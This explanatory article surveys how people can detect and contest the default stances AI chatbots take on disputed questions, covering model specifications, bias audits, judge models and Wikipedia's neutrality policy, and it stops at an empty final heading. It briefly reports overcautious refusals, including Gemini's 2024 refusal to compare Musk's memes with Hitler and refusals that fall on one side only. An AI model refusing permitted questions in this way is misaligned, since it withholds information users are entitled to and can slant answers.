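# How People Can Challenge the Positions an AI Model Takes on Disputed Questions

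## What a default stance is and where it can be changed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get many questions on which people disagree. Examples include whether abortion should be legal, whether a minimum wage reduces employment, and what to call a sea that two countries name differently. Users usually don't say how the model should handle the disagreement. The position, framing or refusal the model gives in that case is its default stance. Sometimes this is an openly stated opinion, but more often it shows only in the choice of a noun or the order of the arguments.

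One model answers millions of people, so its default stance is more like an editorial policy than one person's remark. Someone who thinks the stance is wrong can challenge it, which means asking the developer, with reasons, to change it for everyone. What they should ask for, and whom they should ask, depends on where the stance comes from.

### Why every answer takes some stance

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that an AI model has no neutral answer to fall back on. Moderate views are political positions, just as left-wing and right-wing views are. Taking no position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people rank lower than others do.

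Single answers can have the same problem. Suppose a user asks what share of a public budget should go to schools. A model could dodge by replying that schools serve children between 5 and 18, an example from Fisher and colleagues. If it gives the current share instead, say 30%, some readers will take the figure as an endorsement. An outright refusal is easy to recognise, but it can keep a minority group from learning its rights, and a model that refuses only one side's questions is biased even if each refusal looks harmless. Omission is harder to spot than refusal. Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that people can be deceived in many ways using only true facts. The order of the facts matters too. An answer on nuclear power that opens with Chernobyl and ends on carbon emissions probably leaves a different impression from the same sentences in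 reverse.

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible, but they treat neutrality as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Joseph Raz. A challenger can therefore argue that one wording is fairer than another, but can't reasonably demand an answer with no stance in it.

### Four kinds of disputed question

What counts as a fair answer depends on the kind of dispute. In some disputes, one side denies settled facts. For example, the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism; large studies looked for a link and found none. Giving both sides equal room would be false balance, which means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence strongly favors one.

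An open empirical question is one that evidence could settle but hasn't yet, such as how many jobs, if any, a large rise in the minimum wage destroys. On these questions, a model is more likely to err by answering confidently in either direction. Other disputes are conflicts of values, which more data would not settle. People who agree on every fact still disagree about whether the law should let a terminally ill person ask a doctor for help in dying. A third kind of dispute is over a name or a definition. Japan and South Korea agree on which water they mean, but Japan calls it the "Sea of Japan" and South Korea calls it the "East Sea". A model can decline to say who is right about assisted dying, but it can hardly discuss the sea without using a name for it.

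Many disputes mix these classes of question. Whether a particular massacre was a genocide depends partly on what happened and partly on what the word means. People also fight over the classification, because the side that is losing on the evidence has reason to present the matter as a clash of values, and the side that is ahead will want to call it settled. Many challenges will amount to complaints that the model has put a question in the wrong class.

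### The layers that produce a stance

Several layers shape an answer, and different people control them.

The earliest influence on a model's default stance is its training text. The developer trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of writing, and the model picks up common framings along with the grammar. If most English-language pages write "Sea of Japan", the model will tend to do the same, without anyone at the company having chosen that name. The developer then trains the model further on preferred answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the developer rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. Fisher and colleagues note that slant can enter through the text or through the people giving feedback, often by accident and sometimes on purpose. People outside the company can't directly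 change the training text or the feedback.

A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave, and it serves mainly as a target for the people building them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's Model Spec an interface rather than an implementation. It says the spec is written mainly for human readers and usually aims zero to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour. OpenAI trains its models towards the spec and tests them against it, but admits that its production models fall short. Training may lag behind a new version or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it cannot cover every case that comes up in real use.

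Someone challenging an objectionable answer needs to know whether it breaks the specification or follows it. If it breaks the specification, the complaint is that the model has a bug; otherwise, the challenger has to argue that the rule itself is wrong. OpenAI says one reason it publishes the specification is to let readers tell bugs from intended behavior.

The next place a default stance can be changed is the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives the model before the user's first message. The operator may be the developer or another company that has built a product on the model, and it can rewrite the prompt without retraining the model. Fisher and colleagues write that Anthropic has used system prompts to steer its models away from subjective political questions, and that such prompts handle implicit bias and coded language poorly. OpenAI has committed never to use system messages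 to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT, but this commitment doesn't cover other companies' products. Some services also run separate filters on questions and answers, so a refusal may come from a filter rather than the model.

When a model searches the web, its answer also draws on the pages it retrieves. Its stance may then come largely from whichever sites came up first, and it can shift from one day to the next. The last layer is specific to the user and includes instructions in the conversation, standing preferences, and memory, the feature that carries details over from earlier chats. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October 29, 2026 revision of its Model Spec added a section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. Because a slant may come from what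 the model remembers about the user, a screenshot of a slanted answer proves little by itself.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI uses a "chain of command" to resolve conflicts between instructions. Every rule in the Model Spec and every instruction from a developer or user has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the higher one, in spirit as well as letter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Platform rules (OpenAI's own) come first, followed by the developer, the user, the guidelines, and untrusted text. Within a level, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and later instructions override earlier ones. The wording has since changed, and OpenAI now calls the top level "root", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the October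 revision.

Retrieved web pages normally count as untrusted text, so the model should not follow a command hidden in one. The page's facts and framing can still influence its answer.

OpenAI divides its rules into hard rules and defaults. Neither users nor developers can lift a hard rule, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Hard rules are mostly prohibitions, and OpenAI says it keeps them few because they can limit intellectual freedom. Defaults apply when nobody has stated a preference, and they have two levels. A guideline-level default, such as tone, can change in response to hints, so a user who writes in clipped sentences may get clipped replies. A user-level default changes only when someone explicitly asks for it. Mowshowitz's list of the February 2025 rules places the objective point of view at user level.

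A user whose saved chats often mention church might ask whether assisted dying should be legal. The model may adapt its vocabulary, but it should not tilt the argument towards the conclusion it expects this person to like. If the user writes "give me the best case against", the model should make that case. OpenAI's reason is that people's trust depends on truthfulness and objectivity, and an explicit request keeps any departure from them visible. The October revision kept this rule. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers may ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear.

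Another argument for the rule is that people tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views, as Fisher and colleagues note from earlier research. A model free to act on hints would drift towards telling people on each side what they already believe, leaving no common default for anyone to challenge.

OpenAI wants models to follow this hierarchy instead of their own idea of the social good because, it argues, the company would otherwise end up ruling on moral questions on a very broad scale. That is a fair reason for models to follow instructions, but it doesn't apply to defaults. When people give no instruction, OpenAI's choice of default already determines how the model treats the question.

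### Changing the answer for oneself and for everyone

Users can override a default for themselves with one sentence, and the change takes effect immediately. This is enough for many purposes. OpenAI concedes in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its defaults will not suit all users and contexts.

But an override only helps someone who has noticed the stance. It also doesn't help people who want to change what others read. A Korean geography teacher who gets her own chatbot to write "East Sea" hasn't changed what students in Canada see. Users can't override hard rules at all, so the only remedy is to revise them.

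On August 18, 2026, OpenAI changed how the Spec tells models to handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The change matters for disputed questions because many of them contain a premise. OpenAI reports that any employee can propose a change and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Outsiders have no part in the approval, but they can send feedback or publish criticism, and the company credits them with many past changes.

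### The case for contesting decisions together

Tegan Cohen and Nicolas Suzor, two legal scholars in Australia, think this sort of arrangement is inadequate. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (2024), they observe that AI companies promise to serve the public interest, but people don't agree on what that requires, so the main question is who decides. Companies have tried polls and citizens' panels. Polls show what most people prefer, and most people may overlook a harm that falls only on a few. Panels leave some people out, and the company usually picks the agenda. Cohen and Suzor conclude that people outside the company also need ways to challenge its decisions as groups.

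Groups need a formal way to bring challenges because existing appeal procedures mostly handle one person's complaint about one output. Few people have the time or expertise to pursue such a complaint, and it may be impossible to see a system-wide fault from a single case. Without a formal route, campaigners rely on personal contacts or public scandal, which favours the well connected.

Cohen and Suzor set three conditions:

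- People must be able to organise, with routes open to groups when a company makes its rules as well as when it enforces them.
- Power must be divided among several partly independent bodies that check one another.
- Outsiders need information that does not come only from the company.

One cited example of badly divided power is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in late 2023 without giving clear reasons, then reversed the decision under pressure from staff and investors.

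Cohen and Suzor argue from democratic theory, with illustrations. They don't measure whether contestation produces better decisions, and they accept that not every decision should be open to every public. They also know that open procedures attract organised groups, but they answer that such groups will coordinate anyway, and that ignoring them only hides what they are doing. Evidence of how open contestation works in practice has to come from an institution that has used it for a long time.

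### Wikipedia and the stages of a challenge

Wikipedia, founded in 2001, is a free online encyclopedia written by volunteers. Readers can change most articles, and their changes usually go live immediately, without approval from an editor-in-chief. The software keeps the old versions, and anyone can compare two versions line by line. Each article also has a public history page that lists every change, who made it and when, usually with a short reason.

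A Wikipedia editor who dislikes a change can revert it, which restores the earlier text. If the other editor reverts back, both are supposed to stop and discuss the matter on the talk page, the article's public discussion page. Administrators, who are experienced volunteers chosen by other editors, can lock a page against editing or block an account, but they have no extra say over what an article should state. The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers and mostly leaves content to the volunteers.

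The comparison with AI is weak because readers of a Wikipedia article all see the same text, so the parties to a dispute know what they are disputing. A model writes a new answer each time, and even a model that is balanced on average can give a slanted reply. The closest equivalent to a shared page is the model specification. OpenAI's is public and has a changelog, but outsiders can't edit it, and changing its text does not by itself change the model.

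In either setting, a challenge has to pass through roughly the same stages:

1. The challenger shows that the stance exists and is the default, and not a product of one user's history.
2. The challenger names the rule that the stance breaks, or argues that the rule itself is wrong.
3. Both sides bring sources and expertise, and somebody judges how much each should count.
4. Other people, including those who like things as they are, get a chance to answer.
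5. A person or body with the authority to decide does so and gives reasons.
6. Someone carries out the decision and checks that it worked, which takes minutes on Wikipedia and may mean retraining for a model.
7. The losing side can appeal, or reopen the question when the evidence changes.

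## Showing that a model takes a side

To challenge a model's default stance, a person first has to show that it has one. The obvious evidence is a screenshot, but a developer can easily dismiss it, and even a systematic test may not convince them. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* in The Washington Post, Schaul (2026) asked six AI models political questions and found that most of them favoured left-leaning arguments. The Post asked every question five times and published its code, but OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers.

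### Why a screenshot is weak evidence

A one-sided answer in a screenshot may result from the user's saved memory, or just from chance, since the model writes a new answer each time. If a model gives a one-sided answer 5% of the time (an invented figure), someone who asks twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one such answer, and will probably post it rather than the others.

The wording of a prompt also affects the answer. The Post capped answers at 30 words, which leaves little room for two sides of an argument, and an Anthropic spokesperson objected that most people don't use Claude that way. Models also change. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the traits chatbots associated with US candidates in 2024 shifted over time.

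A useful complaint gives the exact prompts, the model version, the settings and the date. It covers many wordings of the question, each tried more than once, and includes the answers that seem balanced.

### Forced-choice questionnaires

The easiest method is to give the model a political quiz written for people and place its answers on a left-right scale. Researchers at Brookings did this with seven chatbots and found that all except Grok had changed little in response to the new politics in Washington.

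Quizzes have well-known faults. Rozado, in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, warns that every political-orientation test has calibration biases, so a model that scores zero may not be neutral. Quizzes also make the model pick from a fixed list, when it might otherwise have explained both positions.

Even the order of the options can change the result. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) offers a simple formula for this:

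P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

P is the chance that the model picks a given option, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's underlying leaning, m is how far the framing pushes the answer, and s is how decisively the model answers. If θ = 0.2, m = 1 and s = 1 (again invented numbers), the model picks the option 77% of the time under one framing and 31% under the other, even though its leaning is the same. A tester who tries only one framing could therefore report either result, depending on which framing they chose.

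The larger problem with quizzes is that few users ask a chatbot to agree or disagree with a slogan. A quiz may reveal a tendency that never shows in ordinary answers, and it can miss slant that appears only when the model writes at length.

### Mirrored prompts

In a mirrored test, the tester makes the same request from two opposing sides and compares how well the model answers each. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analytical questions. A pair counted as even-handed if both answers offered similar depth, engagement and evidence. A pair would score badly if the model wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

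Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as roughly level. However, Claude ran with its system prompt, which tells it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the result, so GPT-5's lower score may be partly due to this difference.

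OpenAI varied the user's tone instead. As OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) explains, the company wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A grader model looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
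- refusing without a good reason

On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107, and OpenAI reports scores about 30% lower for GPT-5. The scale measures how much bias an answer has, but not its direction. The models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and showed more bias on emotionally charged ones, most of all on charged liberal ones. Loaded questions are therefore a poor way to expose a model's default position, because the answer may only reflect the question's slant.

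A challenger can run a small mirrored test without a company's resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she suspects a model writes better speeches for legalising assisted dying than against it. She writes 40 requests for a speech, varying the audience or the wording, and makes two versions of each that are identical except for the side the speech should take. She sends each version five times, with memory off and in a new conversation each time, which gives 400 speeches. Raters, half of them supporters of legalisation and half opponents, score every speech from 1 to 7 for how good a case it makes. They don't know what she suspects.

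For each request, she subtracts the average score of the speeches against from the average score of the speeches for. The mean of the 40 differences is 0.6 points. Their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary between requests, is 1.2. The standard error of the mean is 1.2/√40, or about 0.19, and the 95% confidence interval is:

0.6 ± 2.02 × 0.19 = 0.6 ± 0.38, or from 0.22 to 0.98

Zero lies outside this range, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. She can say that on requests like these, the model serves supporters of legalisation somewhat better. With only eight requests and the same spread, the interval would run from about −0.4 to 1.6, and she could not rule out equal treatment. She should also use 40 requests as her sample size, not 200 pairs of speeches, because the five pairs from each request resemble one another and counting them separately would make the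 interval too narrow.

### What models write when the user takes no side

A model may argue both sides equally well on request and still favor one when the user asks for neither. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues tested for this in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), before the Swedish election of September 13, 2026. They combined 107 political issues, mostly from online quizzes that match voters with parties, with 77 writing tasks, such as a blog post or a policy brief. They wrote three versions of every request, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. Six models produced about 148,000 texts in Swedish.

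When the request took a side, the models usually took the same side, but they differed on neutral requests. GPT Chat Latest wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, while Grok 4.3 wrote mostly one-sided texts supporting the proposal on 50. No model mostly opposed any proposal. Bruinsma and colleagues caution that the choice and wording of the proposals may partly explain this.

The results on gender show how much a question's wording can mislead. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, even though the two proposals point in opposite political directions. These models seem to have mostly agreed with whatever the request proposed. Grok scored −0.46 on the first proposal and +1.92 on the second, taking the conservative side both times. Someone who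 tested only the repeal question would have called all six models conservative.

The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A model could also score closest to a party without favoring it, because Bruinsma and colleagues coded every party position as plus or minus 1 or 2. A model that always wrote balanced text would score zero, which is nearest to the party with the mildest positions.

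### Human ratings of slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, asked ordinary Americans to judge whether AI models' answers were slanted. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) describes how they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Participants then compared anonymised answers in pairs and judged which was more biased, if either was, and in which direction. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people.

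On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives average scores for two models, where a negative score means a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17 and leaned towards the Democrats on 27 topics. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02 and showed no slant on 21 topics.

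When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant, and Republicans noticed the change most. A challenger can cite this to argue that a new system prompt might fix the problem without retraining.

Rankings of models don't carry over well from one test to another. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Grok was the most left-leaning model in a rerun on models available by late summer 2025. A year later, Grok 4.3 stood out in a Swedish study of six models for its conservative answers on migration, crime and gender. OpenAI's model was the most balanced in that study. But The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that in the Post's test, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, the highest share of any model. The tests differed in model versions, languages, questions and the space allowed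 for answers, so a complaint that "ChatGPT leans left" is too vague for a developer to act on.

### Audits in users' own accounts

Most of these tests reach the model through an API, an interface that lets other software use it. People who use the app get a different product, which adds the company's system prompt, tools and memory, so Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) ran its audit inside people's own accounts.

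CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, a browser extension sent each question four times from every account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The difference between the two memory-off answers showed how much answers vary by chance, so the researchers could see whether memory made a difference beyond that.

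Turning memory on changed the slant of answers only a little. An answer with memory and one without differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

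This audit measured how memory changes the model's default answers, not whether those defaults favor a side. Someone challenging the defaults would look at the answers given with memory off. Even those aren't fully anonymous because, according to CITP, the model can often still see a user's full name and rough location.

### Who judges the answers

| Measurement | Models covered | Main judge |
|---|---|---|
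| Polarization Research Lab | 24 models, including o3 and gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25 | 10,007 Americans |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 instant, GPT-5 thinking | GPT-5 thinking |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Schaul | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gab's Arya | A reporter |
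| Bruinsma and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2512, GPT Chat Latest (May 5, 2026), Grok 4.3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| CITP | ChatGPT in users' accounts, October 31 to November 3, 2026 | Two AI models, from Anthropic and OpenAI |

OpenAI and Anthropic each used its own models to grade its own models. Hall compares this to students grading their own exams. A model that picked up a slant in training may fail to detect it, and the public has little reason to trust the result.

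The available checks don't show crude favouritism. Claude gave two competitors' models higher scores than it gave the Claude models, and when Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample, the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports a more direct test, comparing a judge's verdicts on its own answers with two other judges' verdicts on the same answers. Gemini 3 Flash graded its own answers slightly more harshly than the other judges did, by 0.45 percentage points. But a second grader can't correct for the developer's choice of topics and criteria.

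Agreement between AI judges also cannot rule out a slant they all share. If every judge reads mildly left-leaning text as neutral, they will agree on the wrong label. Grimmer told Fox Business that the models could not assess bias the way the human respondents did. Judges may also err in the opposite direction. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, which would make a chatbot look more left-wing than it is.

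How closely AI judges match human ratings seems to depend on the material. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compares AI and human ratings of 250 news segments. The ratings from each of three proprietary models accounted for about 82–84% of the variation in the human ratings, even though earlier work had found that the models had different political leanings. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a much weaker correlation for chatbot answers, 0.626, or about 39% of the variation. That check used only 100 answers, from the condition where the AI judges disagreed most. Still, slant is probably harder to grade in a chatbot's careful prose than in partisan television.

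Correlation also fails to detect a constant error. A judge that otherwise agrees with human raters but places every answer one point too far left would still correlate perfectly with them. This matters less in the Princeton audit, which compares scores with memory on and memory off, because the error shifts both equally. In a mirrored test the error doesn't cancel out, because a slanted judge may score one side's essays higher.

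*Poli-Bias* (2026), which measures how models treat opposing countries in international conflicts, describes checks that a challenger could copy. The researchers used a judge model from a family they were not testing, then rescored everything with a second judge. They also hid the countries' names to see whether the scores changed, and had two people rate 50 pairs without seeing the AI scores. The main conclusions held under these checks. Bruinsma and colleagues had prepared 540 texts for human coding but had not finished the coding when they published, so their figures depend on Gemini's labels for now.

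### When equal treatment is the wrong target

A model can get a perfect score for balance by treating settled questions as open. In the Post's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers and was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for resources. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, and that demanding balance on them would water down facts or basic rights.

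Hall partly agrees with this, although his own study rewards answers that readers see as neutral. He told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea" and that some matters of fact or principle may matter more than whether an answer seems slanted. His example of balance gone wrong is Gemini's refusal in February 2024 to say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done society more harm.

The objection limits where equal treatment applies, but it doesn't invalidate the method. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly chose questions that depend on values, where a consistent tilt needs a justification. On whether vaccines cause autism, the right test is accuracy, and a model may be right to argue one side better than the other. A challenger therefore has to say what kind of question it is before choosing a measure. Other targets are possible, such as Stray's "maximum equal approval", under which both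 sides approve of the answers equally and as much as possible.

### What only the developer can measure

Outsiders can measure how a released model answers a given set of prompts and how people of different politics rate the answers. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun its test on a newer version of a model. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continuous monitoring, which would show officials and voters how AI is affecting politics and help them influence it. Ratings from panels of people are harder to repeat, and Hall considers large surveys like his too expensive to run regularly.

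Outsiders can't see how often slanted answers reach real users. OpenAI estimates from a sample of its traffic that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but those responses include many unrelated to politics, such as recipes and code. If, hypothetically, 1% of responses were about politics, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias under the same estimate. Nobody outside the company can check the estimate or the actual share of responses that are political. OpenAI also excluded answers that use web search from its evaluation, so testing for slant in the choice of sources requires a separate audit.

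A mirrored test can show that a model favours one side, but it can't show whether the training text, the human feedback or an unpublished system prompt is responsible. The developer needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. Before release, it can test versions of the model with and without each of these influences, and compare the results with its broader Model Spec Evals.

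## The neutrality rule on Wikipedia and in model specifications

A test can show that a model treats two sides differently, but the developer can reply that the difference is justified. To rebut that, a challenger needs a standard for what a fair answer looks like. Wikipedia's editors have argued since 2001 over one such standard, the neutral point of view (NPOV). The AI companies' rules on contested topics resemble it in several places.

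### What NPOV asks of an article

Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy, an article must represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, fairly and in proportion to their prominence in those sources. Editors describe the dispute without taking part in it, and they don't have to find a midpoint between the sides. The editors of an article can't agree to set the rule aside, even if all of them want a slanted article.

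The words "in proportion" refer to due weight, which means that a view gets space according to its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of how many editors or members of the public hold it. Editors argue separately about which sources are reliable. If good sources split about evenly, the article should describe both positions and balance them. If nearly all of them agree, a tiny minority view usually gets no mention outside an article about that view. The article on the Earth, for example, leaves out modern belief in a flat Earth. Apart from word count, a paragraph's position or the choice of picture can also give one side more weight.

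False balance is the opposite mistake. The policy illustrates it with a sentence that cites Simon Wiesenthal, the Nazi hunter, on the Holocaust and adds that David Irving, a Holocaust denier, disputes the account. The sentence names one person for each side, so a reader could think historians are divided.

The rule also requires editors to reserve "Wikipedia's voice", meaning plain statements with no attribution, for facts that reliable sources don't seriously dispute. They attribute opinions to the people who hold them, and do the same with factual claims on which good sources conflict. Attribution can mislead by making an undisputed fact look like a disputed opinion, as in "Some doctors believe that measles is contagious". "Many people think" is also a poor attribution because readers can't tell who those people are or how many there are.

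The rule is looser for names. Editors may use a name that seems to take a side, such as "Boston Massacre", if reliable sources commonly use it. A Korean teacher who objected to "Sea of Japan" on Wikipedia would therefore have to show what reliable sources, especially English-language ones, call the sea, not just that the name offends people.

### How the undue-weight clauses grew

Wikipedia grew out of Nupedia, an online encyclopedia written by experts. Nupedia's policy from 2000, quoted in the blog post *neutral point of view* (2011), was that authors should mention the opposing views taken seriously by "any significant minority of experts (or concerned parties)". Jimmy Wales, who founded Wikipedia with Larry Sanger, then wrote a short statement in which he asked for text that supporters and opponents could both accept. In a draft of January 2002, Sanger told editors to represent all sides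 fairly and never to imply that one was correct.

An early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy contains Sanger's sentence, with the qualification that articles comparing views need not give a minority view as much space as a popular one. Space should reflect each view's support among experts "or among the concerned parties". Under the same version, editors need not "give equal validity" to completely repugnant views, but they should write as if every position were at least plausible.

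In September 2003 Wales proposed a rougher test on a mailing list. It should be easy to support a majority view from standard reference works, and easy to name prominent people who hold a significant minority view. He wrote that the view of an extremely small minority doesn't belong on Wikipedia, even if it is true and the editor can prove it. The current policy includes a paraphrase of his test.

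Today's text differs from the early one in two ways that matter for a challenge. A view's weight now depends only on reliable sources, no longer on the concerned parties as well. The warning about equal validity, which once covered repugnant views, now covers every minority view, fringe theory and extraordinary claim.

The way editors applied the neutrality rule changed along with its text. Steinsson (2024) argues in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* that editors who lost disputes over the rules became discouraged and left, while the winners stayed. The wording alone doesn't settle how editors apply the rule. The Croatian Wikipedia has the same core rules as the English one, but its articles have lent credence to pseudohistory. According to *Templates and sovereignty*, small groups created many of the most important rules in five language editions and claimed that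 their decisions reflected consensus.

### Sanger's objection

In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Sanger argues that Wikipedia has redefined neutrality to favour the views of an establishment he describes as globalist, academic, secular and progressive. He says that editors who first judge which sources are reliable and which views are significant have already decided which view to favour, and can then call the result neutral. He wants Wikipedia to drop its language about false balance and generally give competing views equal space. Articles would call a claim false in Wikipedia's own voice only if agreement were universal, which he thinks is extremely rare.

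Some of the articles he criticizes would violate the current policy too. He reports that an article on British grooming gangs had "moral panic" in its title for four months, until press coverage led to a new title. He also says that editors first banned the lab-leak theory of COVID-19's origin or labelled it a conspiracy theory, and that in June 2025 an article still said no evidence supported it. He believes mainstream scientists now find the theory plausible but unproven. If they do, the article gave the theory too little weight under the current policy, and an editor could challenge the article without changing the policy.

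The article on Yahweh is a better example for Sanger. It opens by describing Yahweh as an ancient Semitic deity who headed a pantheon, which Sanger calls the view of secular professors. Believers are surely concerned parties in a dispute about God, so the early policy gave them a claim to space in the article that the current one doesn't, and the change of policy probably did affect what the article says.

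Critics usually reply that equal space misleads readers. Suppose 97 of 100 specialists hold one view and 3 hold another. Two columns of the same length would suggest an even split, even if every sentence in them were true. The early policy included this argument, so the idea of proportional space is older than Sanger's account suggests. Equal space also depends on how people count the views. If a disease has one accepted explanation and four fringe ones, the accepted explanation gets a fifth of the article, and anyone could reduce that share by inventing another theory. Sanger accepts that when there are many views, space may sometimes have to be proportional to support, but he calls this an imperfect solution.

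Sanger's rule would do more harm in a chatbot than in an encyclopedia. A parent who asks a chatbot whether the measles vaccine causes autism may read one short answer and no sources. Under his rule, that answer would give researchers and their opponents about equal space and leave the parent to decide.

Sanger is still right that due weight moves the argument to the choice of sources. He also accepts that Wikipedia can't include every view, because there are many cranks. Under either rule, somebody has to decide which views to exclude, and a challenger needs to know who decided and why.

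### What the model specifications ask for

OpenAI's rule looks a lot like Wikipedia's. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the defaults in the spec's first version, which include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The first of these was still a section heading in the February 2025 version, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. Under that heading, the model is supposed to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, and make clear how much support each one has. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes a line from the same version that calls refusing to discuss a topic "itself a form of agenda".

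The default about changing minds is easy to misread as a requirement that models have no effect on people's opinions. Stray argues that a model trained to meet that requirement would learn to hide good arguments or even lie. He cites an experiment from early 2024 in which talking with language models moved people up to two percentage points towards saying they would vote for Joe Biden. In his view, whether that shift shows bias depends on whether sound arguments moved people or the models left something out.

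Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, emphasizes reticence more. Under it, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer its political opinions. Claude should also represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking.

The same answer can pass under one of these rules and fail under another. The origin of COVID-19 is an example, assuming that most published research favours an animal source while a sizeable minority of qualified people take a laboratory accident seriously. Answer A states the animal origin as fact and dismisses the alternative. Answer B presents the animal origin as the majority view, gives it more space, and attributes the laboratory theory to those who hold it. Answer C gives the two theories equally long paragraphs and doesn't say which has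 more support. The verdicts below are based on a plain reading of each rule, and a developer could dispute some of them.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's NPOV | Fails: states a contested claim as fact | Passes | Fails: false balance |
| Sanger | Fails: takes a side | Wording passes, unequal space doesn't | Passes |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | Fails: dismisses a significant view | Passes | Fails: hides the level of support |
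| Anthropic's constitution | Fails: one perspective without consensus | Passes | Probably passes |

If the question were whether vaccines cause autism, an answer like A would pass under every rule except Sanger's. Most of the dispute is therefore about the assumption of how much support each view has. A Wikipedia editor can challenge that assumption by pointing to a sentence and its source. A chatbot's answer often cites no source, and the model itself determines which views count as significant.

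The wording of the rule can also change, so a challenger should quote the current version. OpenAI adjusted some defaults in its October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

### Maximum equal approval

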